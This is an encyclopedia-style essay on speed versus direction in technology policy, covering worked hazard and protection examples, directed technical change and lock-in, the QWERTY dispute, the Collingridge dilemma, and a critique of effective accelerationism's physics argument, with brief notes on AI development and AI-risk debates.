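# Speed and Direction in Technology Policy: Effective Accelerationism, Techno-Optimism and Their Alternatives

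## What speed and direction mean in technology policy

Technology policy is the budgets, laws and rules that governments use to influence what people invent, how soon they invent it and who may use it. In the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), the loudest positions are about speed. Some people want companies to build faster, and others want them to slow down or stop. An older view in economics and science policy is that direction matters too, because the same amount of progress can consist of very different inventions.

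Speed, or pace, is how fast one technology, or technology as a whole, improves. Direction is which technologies advance relative to others, in what order, and for what uses. Doubling every government research budget changes speed but keeps direction roughly the same, while moving a tenth of the government's oil research money into batteries changes direction without changing total spending. In *Distorted Innovation*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) illustrates why direction matters with the work of the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. Their advances early in the twentieth century led to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly raised crop yields, and also to the large-scale production of stronger explosives, which killed millions of people. A measure of how much chemistry advanced would not distinguish between these uses.

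Speed and direction overlap when a single technology is slowed, because other technologies then advance faster relative to it, which changes the direction of technology as a whole. Much of the dispute over the speed of AI is therefore also about direction.

### A worked example

A hypothetical country has 100 units of research effort a year to divide between a method of altering viruses, which could start an epidemic, and vaccines that would contain one. Each unit of effort adds one unit to the stock of capability in its field. Both stocks start at zero and never shrink. The country now devotes 70 units a year to the virus method and 30 to vaccines.

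The government considers speeding up both fields by 50%, slowing both by 50%, or keeping total effort at 100 units but shifting it so that 40 go to the virus method and 60 to vaccines. The stocks then grow as follows, with the hazard before the slash and the protection after it.

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 / 30 | 140 / 60 | 210 / 90 | 280 / 120 | 350 / 150 |
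| Faster | 105 / 45 | 210 / 90 | 315 / 135 | 420 / 180 | 525 / 225 |
| Slower | 35 / 15 | 70 / 30 | 105 / 45 | 140 / 60 | 175 / 75 |
| Redirected | 40 / 60 | 80 / 120 | 120 / 180 | 160 / 240 | 200 / 300 |

Which policy is best depends on what causes the harm. If harm depends only on the level of the hazard and not on the state of the vaccines, the slower policy is best, with 175 units after five years, followed by redirection with 200 and the faster policy with 525.

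If harm follows the ratio of hazard to protection, speed makes no difference. The ratio is 2.33 under the faster policy, the slower policy and no change, and only redirection lowers it, to 0.67. Speed does affect the absolute gap between hazard and protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of AI risk, points out that a gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster than control. This still happens under the slower policy, but the gap widens by 20 units a year instead of 40.

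Harm may also depend on which technology arrives first. Suppose the virus method becomes dangerous at a stock of 105 units and the vaccines become good enough at 60. With no change, the method becomes dangerous after 18 months and the vaccines are ready after 24, which leaves six months of exposure. The faster policy shortens the exposure to four months, and the slower policy lengthens it to twelve because it also slows the vaccines. Under redirection, the vaccines are ready more than a year and a half before the method becomes dangerous.

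That result assumes that all protection comes from research spending, but some does not. According to the same 2026 analysis, testing, standards and coordination between institutions can take longer than changes to software. Suppose protection depends on a system of laboratory inspections that takes three years to set up, regardless of research spending. The faster policy then leaves two years of exposure, while the slower policy leaves none because the danger also takes three years to arrive.

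| What harm depends on | No change | Faster | Slower | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard stock after five years | 350 | 525 | 175 | 200 |
| Units of hazard per unit of protection | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Months exposed, if research supplies the protection | 6 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Months exposed, if protection takes three years regardless | 18 | 24 | 0 | 4.5 |

Writers on catastrophe distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition, from step risk, which comes with the arrival of a technology itself. Counting months of exposure is a suitable way to measure state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction to risks that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. It treats advanced AI as probably the largest step risk and concludes that delaying AI by an extra year might reduce total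 risk, even if other dangerous technologies kept advancing. Delaying it by centuries probably would not reduce total risk, because those other technologies would bring step risks of their own.

A stronger redirection, to 30 units of hazard research and 70 of protection, would match or beat the slower policy on every line of the table. But the two kinds of research often cannot be separated, as Haber and Bosch's chemistry shows. Vaccine researchers, for example, may need to study dangerous viruses. The example also leaves out the hazardous technology's benefits and assumes that the government knows which technology is hazardous. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that does not know this. It can learn either by scaling the technology up, which risks an irreversible mistake, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

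### Three questions inside the slogans

Calls to "accelerate" or "pause" technology each combine answers to three separate questions: whether faster is better on average, whether anyone can choose the direction, and who should choose it. Stirling (2009), in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development*, complained that policy debate covers only "how fast?" and "who leads?", and that people who dispute the chosen path are labelled "anti-technology".

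On average, the economic evidence favours speed. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, cite an estimate from three decades of data on American firms that research and development (R&D) returns about 60% to society but only about 15% to the firm that pays for it, so firms do too little of it. But the estimate averages over whatever research those firms did, and it relies on measures of productivity, which would not capture a disaster that has yet to occur. The analysis in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) depends instead on how the number of safe capabilities grows relative to the number of offensive ones. It also puts the usual gap between a scientific discovery and the technology built on it at about twenty years. If that gap holds, faster basic science today would mostly affect the technologies of the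 2040s.

Whether anyone can choose the direction is a separate question. Acemoglu describes a common view that governments should support research generally, for example through tax credits or research infrastructure, and let the market decide which projects to pursue. Many failed government attempts at "picking winners" support that view. He also reviews evidence that direction responds to circumstances. After the Dust Bowl eroded soils in the American Midwest, agricultural innovation shifted toward the crops that had suffered most. This shows that invention follows incentives, but not that a government can set them well. Acemoglu takes a middle position, arguing that markets are best placed to experiment but that prices can steer experiments in the wrong direction when they leave out pollution or other harms. In his view, officials can correct a price without guessing which invention will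 succeed.

Some people's needs shape the direction of technology even when nobody sets out to choose it. Seed developers, for example, focus mainly on the pests and diseases that matter in the United States and other Western countries. Acemoglu reports an estimate that world farm output could rise by about 58% if innovation were better suited to conditions in poorer countries. A person can accept that estimate and still distrust any official body that offered to choose a new direction.

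### What the main instruments change

Governments have a fairly standard set of tools. The classification below describes the main effect of each, though a badly designed version of any of them can have a different effect.

| Instrument | How it works | Mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | The government pays for chosen projects or fields | Both, and direction most when researchers are scarce |
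| R&D tax credits | Firms pay less tax on whatever research they choose to do | Speed |
| Public purchasing | The state buys a product, or promises to, and so gives inventors a market | Direction |
| Taxes on a harmful product | The product costs more, so inventors look for substitutes | Direction, and the speed of the taxed technology |
| Liability | Developers pay for damage after it happens | Direction, toward designs with less risk of a large claim |
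| Standards | A product must pass set tests or include set features | Direction, and speed where approval is slow |
| Export controls | Sellers may not supply certain goods or knowledge to named countries | Speed in the target country, and direction if it develops substitutes |
| Speed limits | A cap restricts how much a technology may scale up in a given period | Speed of the named technology |
| Moratoria | Work above a stated line stops for a time | Both: the named technology halts and effort moves elsewhere |

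The best evidence concerns the first two rows. Bloom and colleagues conclude that a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research increases the amount of research by at least 10% in the long run. They add that grants can target the research with the widest benefits more naturally than tax credits can. Grants can also increase private spending. A 10% increase in publicly funded military research at private firms led to a 3% increase in those firms' own research spending.

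If the number of scientists is fixed, however, extra money raises only their wages, not the quantity of research. A large grant programme in one field then draws its scientists from other fields, so a policy that its sponsors describe as acceleration only redirects research. Training more scientists or admitting them from abroad eases that limit, which is why the same survey ranks these measures highly for the long run.

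Speed limits have been formally proposed more recently. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's version, the limit changes as evidence comes in, so it can rise if a technology proves safe. A moratorium holds the permitted rate at zero until someone lifts it.

### Terms from the AI debate

An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on data, without programmers writing each rule. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and "frontier AI" also covers the companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One measure of how fast AI is advancing is the length of the tasks that models can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's best model of March 2024 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes, and that a model two years later could complete tasks that take twelve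 hours.

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run models. It comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs, and companies can quickly shift it between projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rare measurement of such a shift. On August 7, 2026, early evidence suggested that the company's Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, and OpenAI confined work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. The figures cover one week and one kind of training at one company, but they resemble the redirected policy in the worked example much more than the slower one.

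An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or programming environment and sometimes delegating parts of the job to other agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

Agents of this sort already help to build AI. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. This trend could end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that AI has not reached that point and may never do so. But even when AI does only part of the research, each year's results add to the next year's effort. The calculation above, which assumed a constant 100 units of research effort a year, then no longer holds. The extra effort could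 also go to protection. Anthropic had agents work on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap under study, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

### The main camps

News outlets group the participants in the AI debate differently. Africanews divides them into "doomers", builders and a cautious middle, while TPR's September 2026 public radio guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, lists more groups. Haggstrom observes in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that few people argue consistently for full speed or a full stop, and that most talk about steering.

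Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want technology, above all AI, and markets to grow faster and without top-down control. Techno-optimists see technology as the main source of human welfare, and the investor Marc Andreessen adds in his 2023 manifesto that markets should drive it with little restraint. According to TPR, the tech right also wants technology to advance quickly, and argues for this mainly on the grounds of American dominance over China.

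Advocates of a pause want a temporary halt to training AI models above a stated level of capability or compute. Supporters of pacing the frontier would limit how fast capabilities rise without halting development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The populist right objects to job losses, the political power of technology companies, and threats to children and traditional values.

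Other camps care more about what gets built. Proponents of differential technological development want protective technologies to advance ahead of dangerous ones. The software developer Vitalik Buterin proposes defensive acceleration (d/acc), which would speed up technologies that defend people and decentralise power. The theory of directed technical change holds that profits, prices and policy determine which kinds of technology people invent. Some economists who work on it want AI research to focus less on replacing workers and more on making them productive. The AI ethics camp prioritises present harms, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, over hypothetical catastrophes. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" reject both utopian and dystopian accounts of it.

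## How economists came to see the direction of innovation as a choice, 1932 to 2016

Economists first used prices to explain the direction of invention. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when labour becomes more expensive relative to machinery, people invent more ways to save labour. Economists call this induced innovation.

The economist Wilfred Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to lower their total costs, and that a pound saved on wages is worth no more to them than a pound saved on machinery. High wages alone therefore give inventors no special reason to save labour. Hicks's account also tied invention to current prices and left out history, although what people can cheaply invent or use today depends on what others adopted before them. Economists worked out the role of history in the 1980s and returned to Salter's objection later.

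### How an early lead can decide the winner

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Engineers learn from seeing a design in use, and users gain from sharing a standard. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it.

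In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modelled a contest between two technologies of this kind. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four top journals turned the paper down over six years before it was published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model, people arrive one at a time and each permanently chooses technology A or technology B. Type R people naturally prefer A, and type S people naturally prefer B. Suppose that before anyone has adopted either technology, an R values A at 10 and B at 7, while an S values A at 7 and B at 12. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value for everyone who comes later. The table shows the same six people, three of each type, arriving in two different orders.

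| Arrival | First order: type | Value of A / B | Choice | Second order: type | Value of A / B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 / 7 | A | S | 7 / 12 | B |
| 2 | R | 12 / 7 | A | S | 7 / 14 | B |
| 3 | R | 14 / 7 | A | R | 10 / 11 | B |
| 4 | S | 13 / 12 | A | R | 10 / 13 | B |
| 5 | S | 15 / 12 | A | R | 10 / 15 | B |
| 6 | S | 17 / 12 | A | S | 7 / 22 | B |

Everyone chooses A in the first order and B in the second, although the people and their tastes are identical. Once A leads by three adopters, even S people choose it, and once B leads by two, even R people choose it. Lock-in begins at either point, because the lead can then only grow.

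If the next arrival is equally likely to be an R or an S, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one at each adoption until it reaches one of those limits, which takes six adoptions on average. The chance that A wins is the distance to B's limit divided by the distance between the two limits, or 2/5. B is the better technology for this population, because its average starting value is 9.5 against 8.5 for A, and both gain equally from adoption. The worse technology therefore wins 40% of the time, even though every adopter chose sensibly.

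Timing also matters, because the subsidy a government needs to offer for B grows with A's lead. When A leads by three, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 will make the next S choose B. When A leads by 50, the subsidy must exceed 95. Arthur warned that a government trying to keep both technologies in use has little room for error, since a small subsidy fails to revive the loser and a large one can drive out the leader.

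The result depends on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources. The model also assumes that nobody owns either technology and that buyers cannot wait. A company that owned B could sell it cheaply at first to gain users, which would make the inferior technology less likely to win.

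Historical cases of lock-in are hard to prove for a related reason. Arthur suggested that petrol cars gained their decisive advantage over steam cars in America between 1896 and 1898, and that steam cars might have been better if they had been developed as much. They never were, so the comparison relies on engineering estimates.

### The dispute over the keyboard

The most famous supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to the typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes developed between 1867 and 1873. Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the metal bars that carried the letters from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were already selling typewriters that avoided the jamming problem. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

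David attributed this to touch typing, which typists first learned on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Employers bought the keyboard that trained typists knew, and new typists learned the keyboard that employers had. The whole system became cheaper as it spread. Retraining was expensive for typists, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the skills typists already had. David concluded that the market had standardised on "the wrong system" at an early stage. As evidence he cited the US Navy's wartime experiments with a later layout, patented by August Dvorak. The Navy had reported that the faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

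Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there is almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their popular account, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they eventually found the Navy report, which was held by a group promoting the Dvorak layout. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while 18 retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy had scored the groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but used averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

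Later ergonomic studies found Dvorak to be between 2% and 6% faster than QWERTY. That advantage could easily be too small to justify retraining an experienced typist, in which case staying with QWERTY is sensible and not a market failure. Laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), also provide evidence against bad lock-in. Participants never stayed with an inferior product for long, although they did not have to discard years of training to switch, as typists would.

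QWERTY also worked very well on the machine it came from. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have made neighbouring type bars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. They conclude that QWERTY was a clever design and a poor example of an accident locking in an inferior standard. Yet Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had found strong support for David's and Arthur's view that specific historical circumstances shaped the keyboard's development. The two findings are compatible. Engineers chose the layout well for an 1870s machine, and it has outlived that machine by a century, which shows that history can keep a standard in place. But the evidence that changing it would bring large gains is weak.

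### Too early to know, too late to change

Lock-in is a particular problem for people who want to control a technology's harms, as David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched in industry and daily life that change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads.

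In the adoption example, the government can redirect the market for just over 1 when A leads by three, but by then few people have used either technology, and nobody can be sure that B is better. Since even better forecasts would often fail, Collingridge advised governments to favour technologies and policies that they could correct cheaply if they proved mistaken. However, flexible systems give up some of the savings that come from settling on one design, and his advice offers little help when the first serious error is irreversible.

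In a 2009 paper on the direction of innovation, Andy Stirling draws a political conclusion from lock-in. Several technological paths are usually feasible, but a society cannot pursue all of them fully, and early support strengthens the chosen ones. A call for "more innovation" therefore leaves unstated the choice of which paths to support. If a government increases funding without discussing direction, most of the money is likely to go to the paths that already have the most researchers and most influential backers.

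Stirling wanted public debate about which direction technology should take and who decides, and he recommended supporting a diverse set of technologies as insurance against ignorance. But if returns to adoption are large, each of those technologies will improve more slowly than a single favourite would. His argument shows that a choice exists, but not that a public body would choose better than the market, or even that anyone can steer technology, which technological determinists dispute.

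### What draws research to one field

The theory of directed technical change gave economists a way to calculate the choice of path. It addresses Salter's argument by considering the seller of an invention instead of the firm that uses it. The seller cares how much the invention will earn, not which of the customer's costs it reduces. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identified two main forces on those earnings. The price effect encourages inventions that work with scarce resources, because goods made with those resources sell for more. The market-size effect encourages inventions that work with abundant resources, because more people can use them. Hicks had seen something like the first force but not the second, which can reverse his prediction. For example, an increase in the number of skilled workers can lead to more technology designed for them.

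In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) applied the theory to pollution. Their model has a clean sector and a dirty sector, such as renewable and fossil energy. Each scientist chooses a sector and tries to improve one of its machines. A scientist who succeeds earns the profit from that machine for one period. The profit is higher if the sector's output sells at a higher price, if more workers use its machines, and if the scientist starts from a better machine. This last effect, called the existing-productivity effect, arises because inventors build on earlier inventions.

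Write p for the price of clean output divided by the price of dirty output. In the same way, let L be the ratio of clean to dirty workers, A the ratio of clean to dirty machine quality, and η the ratio of the chances that research succeeds. The expected profit from clean research, divided by that from dirty research, is then

Π = η × p^(1/(1−α)) × L × A

Research goes to the clean sector when Π is greater than 1 and to the dirty sector when it is less than 1. The number α measures how much production relies on machines rather than labour. The paper sets it at one third, which makes the exponent on price 1.5. The exponent is greater than 1 because a higher price also leads producers to buy more machines.

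Prices and employment themselves depend on technology. Better machines make a sector's output cheaper, so p = A^(−(1−α)), and the price effect is then exactly 1/A, which cancels the existing-productivity effect. That leaves the market-size effect. How many workers a sector attracts depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is the percentage by which buyers change their ratio of clean to dirty purchases when the relative price changes by 1%. If ε is above 1, the two are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements, which people need together. In the model L = A^((1−α)(ε−1)), so apart from a small correction for progress within the current period,

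Π = η × A^((1−α)(ε−1))

If dirty machines are eight times as good as clean ones and research is equally likely to succeed in either sector, the three effects are as follows.

| Effect on the reward for clean research | Substitutes (ε = 2.5) | Complements (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | × 8 | × 8 |
| Market size | × 1/8 | × 2 |
| Existing productivity | × 1/8 | × 1/8 |
| Clean profit relative to dirty | 1/8 | 2 |

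When the sectors are substitutes, clean research earns an eighth as much as dirty research, so scientists improve dirty machines. This widens the gap and makes clean research even less attractive. The result resembles Arthur's lock-in, but it comes from inventors' incentives and does not require chance events. When the sectors are complements, scientists work on whichever sector is less advanced.

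### When temporary support is enough

With substitutes, the same feedback can favour clean technology. A government can subsidise clean research until clean machines overtake dirty ones, after which the market-size effect keeps scientists in the clean sector without the subsidy. In the example, the subsidy must at first raise the profit from clean research more than eightfold, but the required amount shrinks as clean machines catch up.

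"Temporary" may still mean a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that machines improve by 2% a year in the sector that gets the research. At that rate, an eightfold gap takes about 105 years to close and a twofold gap takes 35. Delay widens the gap, and in one of their simulations, waiting ten years to act does as much harm as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

Moving all research to clean technology does not by itself stop pollution. Better clean machines also make the economy richer, which raises demand for dirty output. To offset this, buyers must switch readily enough from dirty products to clean ones. In the model, they do so only if ε, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 when α is one third. If ε is 3, dirty output eventually falls by about 2% a year. If it is 1.2, dirty output grows by about 0.4% a year, and the government has to restrain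 it permanently. If the two sectors are complements, temporary support has no lasting effect on where scientists work, and the only way to avoid environmental disaster is to stop long-run growth.

The policy conclusion thus depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate it, but tried values of 3 and 10. Clean inputs make up 90% of production within 30 years if the elasticity is 10, but this takes more than a century if it is 3, even if all research moves to clean technology at once. In 2017, Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte used international industry data to estimate the elasticity at about 2 in electricity generation and nearly 3 in other industries. Those estimates exceed the threshold of 1.5, so temporary support could work, but they suggest that the transition would be slow.

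The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with a research subsidy, which changes the technologies available later. In one simulation, a government that uses only the tax must initially set it 40 times higher than if it used both. Research may also shift to clean technology without either policy if the dirty sector depends on a resource, such as oil, that becomes more expensive as it runs out, but this shift won't necessarily happen soon enough.

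### Evidence from energy and car patents

The theory predicts that a higher price for dirty energy will move research away from it. David Popp tested this in a 2002 study, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, using American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies, including solar power and more efficient industrial processes. He compared energy prices with the share of all patents that went to these technologies. A lasting 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased that share by about 3.5%, and more than half of the increase came within five years. Popp also used patent citations to measure how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors. More useful knowledge led to more patents, as the existing-productivity effect implies, and leaving this measure out made the effect of prices look too small.

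In a study of one country, it is hard to separate the effect of energy prices from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, such as government research budgets after the oil crises. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reduced this problem in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) by following individual companies in the car industry. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies depend on different national markets, so two companies can face different fuel prices in the same year. By comparing such companies, the researchers avoided attributing worldwide trends to fuel prices.

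The study found that a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones, and ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019) gives the same figures. The fall in dirty patents shows that companies were changing the direction of their research, not only doing more of it. The study also found that companies with many dirty patents tended to produce more of them, and that companies were influenced by the kind of innovation around them. These findings are direct evidence of the feedback in the 2012 model.

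In an earlier study, Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins examined air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1958 to 1993, and their results clearly show the difference between speed and direction. *Fueling the Innovative Process* reports that they found little evidence that energy prices changed the overall pace of technological change, but that sellers offered more efficient models as energy prices rose. Many of those models had already been technically possible, so some of what looks like induced innovation is a change in which existing designs are sold.

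More recent work qualifies the price effect. Eugenie Dugoua and Todd Gerarden, in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (2023), followed individual inventors and found that when natural gas prices rose, most of the extra clean patents came from people who already worked on clean electricity. Prices alone may therefore change the direction of innovation slowly if few people have the right skills. Acemoglu and three co-authors studied the opposite case, a fall in gas prices, in a 2023 paper on the American shale gas boom. Cheap gas reduced emissions at first by replacing coal, but it also made clean research less profitable. Their model suggests that this could raise emissions in the long run.

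Patents are an imperfect measure, since many are worthless and some inventors keep their work secret. But innovation responds to incentives outside energy too. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population to predict which medicines would gain customers, and found that companies introduced many more new drugs in the categories with growing markets.

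### From energy to general-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, computing or AI, has uses throughout the economy and keeps improving as people find new ones. The finding most likely to apply to such technologies is that researchers move toward work that pays, and that accumulated knowledge keeps them there. The elasticities probably do not apply, because they measure how innovation responds to the price of fuel. The harms of a general-purpose technology also have no common unit that a government could tax, as it can tax tonnes of carbon.

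Good research is also harder to separate from bad in AI. Improving a combustion engine does little for a battery, and the 2012 economic model assumes that progress in one sector does not directly help the other. But an improvement to a general AI model, like Haber and Bosch's chemistry, can serve both protective and harmful uses. The economic model can allow for some shared knowledge, as long as a sector that is far enough ahead advances mainly on its own knowledge. That condition fails if both uses always depend on the same underlying system.

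The elasticity of substitution is the greatest uncertainty. Wind power replaces coal power because both deliver the same electricity. Some protective technologies similarly replace a dangerous product, as a safer chemical replaces a toxic one, and temporary support might establish them permanently. Others, such as safety tests for AI models, are useful only alongside the technology they protect against. If buyers insist on having both, the market will reward work on whichever is behind. But if buyers don't insist because the harm falls on other people, neither the market nor a temporary subsidy will keep protection advancing. A government would then have to pay for it or require it for as long as the danger lasts.

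## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics, 2022 onward

Economists who study directed technical change think prices and governments can alter the direction of technology. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) believe that physics sets a direction, toward more intelligence and greater use of energy, and that people should speed up progress along it. Their name, and their view of capitalism as a process that drives itself, come from a much darker philosophy.

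### From Nick Land to Beff Jezos

In the 1990s the English philosopher Nick Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes his lasting subject as the way capitalism and AI speed up inhuman processes and limit what people can do about them. According to Spike Art Magazine, the unit's best-known idea was that technology and capitalism form a positive feedback loop. Land did not expect people to benefit. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote, a line Dean (2017) uses as an epigraph in *Notes on Blacceleration*. Land also thought it hopeless to try to steer the process. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* explains that, in his view, capitalism has absorbed every attempt to redirect it. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land predicts that people will be too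 slow to deal with accelerationism coherently.

The critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" as a pejorative term, as Alex Williams recalled in a 2013 essay for e-flux. That year Williams and Nick Srnicek published their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. According to Cunningham's *A Marxist Heresy*, the manifesto urged the left to recover an accelerationist tendency it had suppressed. Williams and Srnicek wanted to keep the technology that capitalism had produced and put it to other uses. They disagreed with Land about direction and accused him of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that a society can move very fast along a fixed course without discovering anything new.

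E/acc adopted Land's support for markets but not his pessimism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's launch to May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. In July 2022, Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

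In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding the AI hardware company Extropic. The magazine identified him from recordings of Jezos's voice and details Jezos had given about himself. Verdon then gave a long interview under both names on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

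Verdon explained his pseudonym in July 2026 on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He had wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status. He also took the position furthest from the AI safety camp, even where his own views were more moderate, because social media rewarded extremes and he wanted to create a counterweight. Some of the early writing is therefore deliberately one-sided. But he still defends the physics and plans to formalise it in academic papers, so the argument is worth testing properly.

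### The argument in six steps

Verdon and Bayeslord wrote the *Notes* as a loose string of points. Put in order, their argument runs as follows.

1. Matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy, which is energy that can do work, and to turn it into entropy. Futures in which this happens are exponentially more likely. This process is "dissipative adaptation".
2. Life, evolution and intelligence are products of that process. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster, and intelligence helps them find more of it.
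3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism sends resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Competition among varied organisations finds useful things better than control from above. Variety speeds up adaptation, and no controller can understand so complex a system.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation to grow and to capture more energy.
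6. None of this depends on biology. To spread to the stars, intelligence must move to non-biological materials, and people should work on that directly.

The practical conclusion is that companies should build AI quickly and governments should mostly stay out of the way.

### What England's bound shows

The first premise cites the physicist Jeremy England. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which a journal published in 2013, worked out how much heat a thing must give off to copy itself. His result depends on entropy, a measure of disorder. The more entropy a change produces, the less likely the change is to reverse. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, writes England's bound as

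Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, δ is the rate at which each one reverts to the exact ingredients that went into it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term Δs_tot is the total entropy that making one copy produces, which is the change in entropy inside the system plus the heat released to the surroundings divided by temperature.

One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. The bound requires it to give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the real reaction gives off about 10. DNA has a half-life of about 30 million years, so to copy itself as quickly by the same reaction, it would have to give off at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply.

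The formula can also be rearranged to show that g is at most δ × e^(Δs_tot), so each extra unit of entropy multiplies the maximum growth rate by about 2.7. This is the closest the bound comes to the exponential favour in the first premise, but it only limits growth and does not push anything toward that limit. Ruelle (2015), who derived England's relation by another route in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, writes only that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. A bacterium that merely leaked heat would dissipate more without growing faster. The limit is also lower for durable replicators, as the DNA example shows, so the bound does not favour growth and persistence together.

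The same confusion affects the claim about futures. Any change must produce entropy at least equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of its forward probability to its reverse probability. High dissipation therefore makes a change hard to undo, but not necessarily likely. Suppose change A has a 10% chance of happening and a 1% chance of reversing, while change B has a 0.1% chance of happening and a one-in-a-billion chance of reversing. A must produce at least 2.3 units of entropy and B at least 13.8. B is the more dissipative change, but A is 100 times as likely to happen.

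England later proposed dissipative adaptation, the hypothesis that matter under an outside drive, such as light or a chemical fuel, may settle into arrangements that absorb energy well from that particular drive. The outcome depends on the drive and the starting state, and the hypothesis does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use. Verdon and Bayeslord credit dissipative adaptation to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines several separate results.

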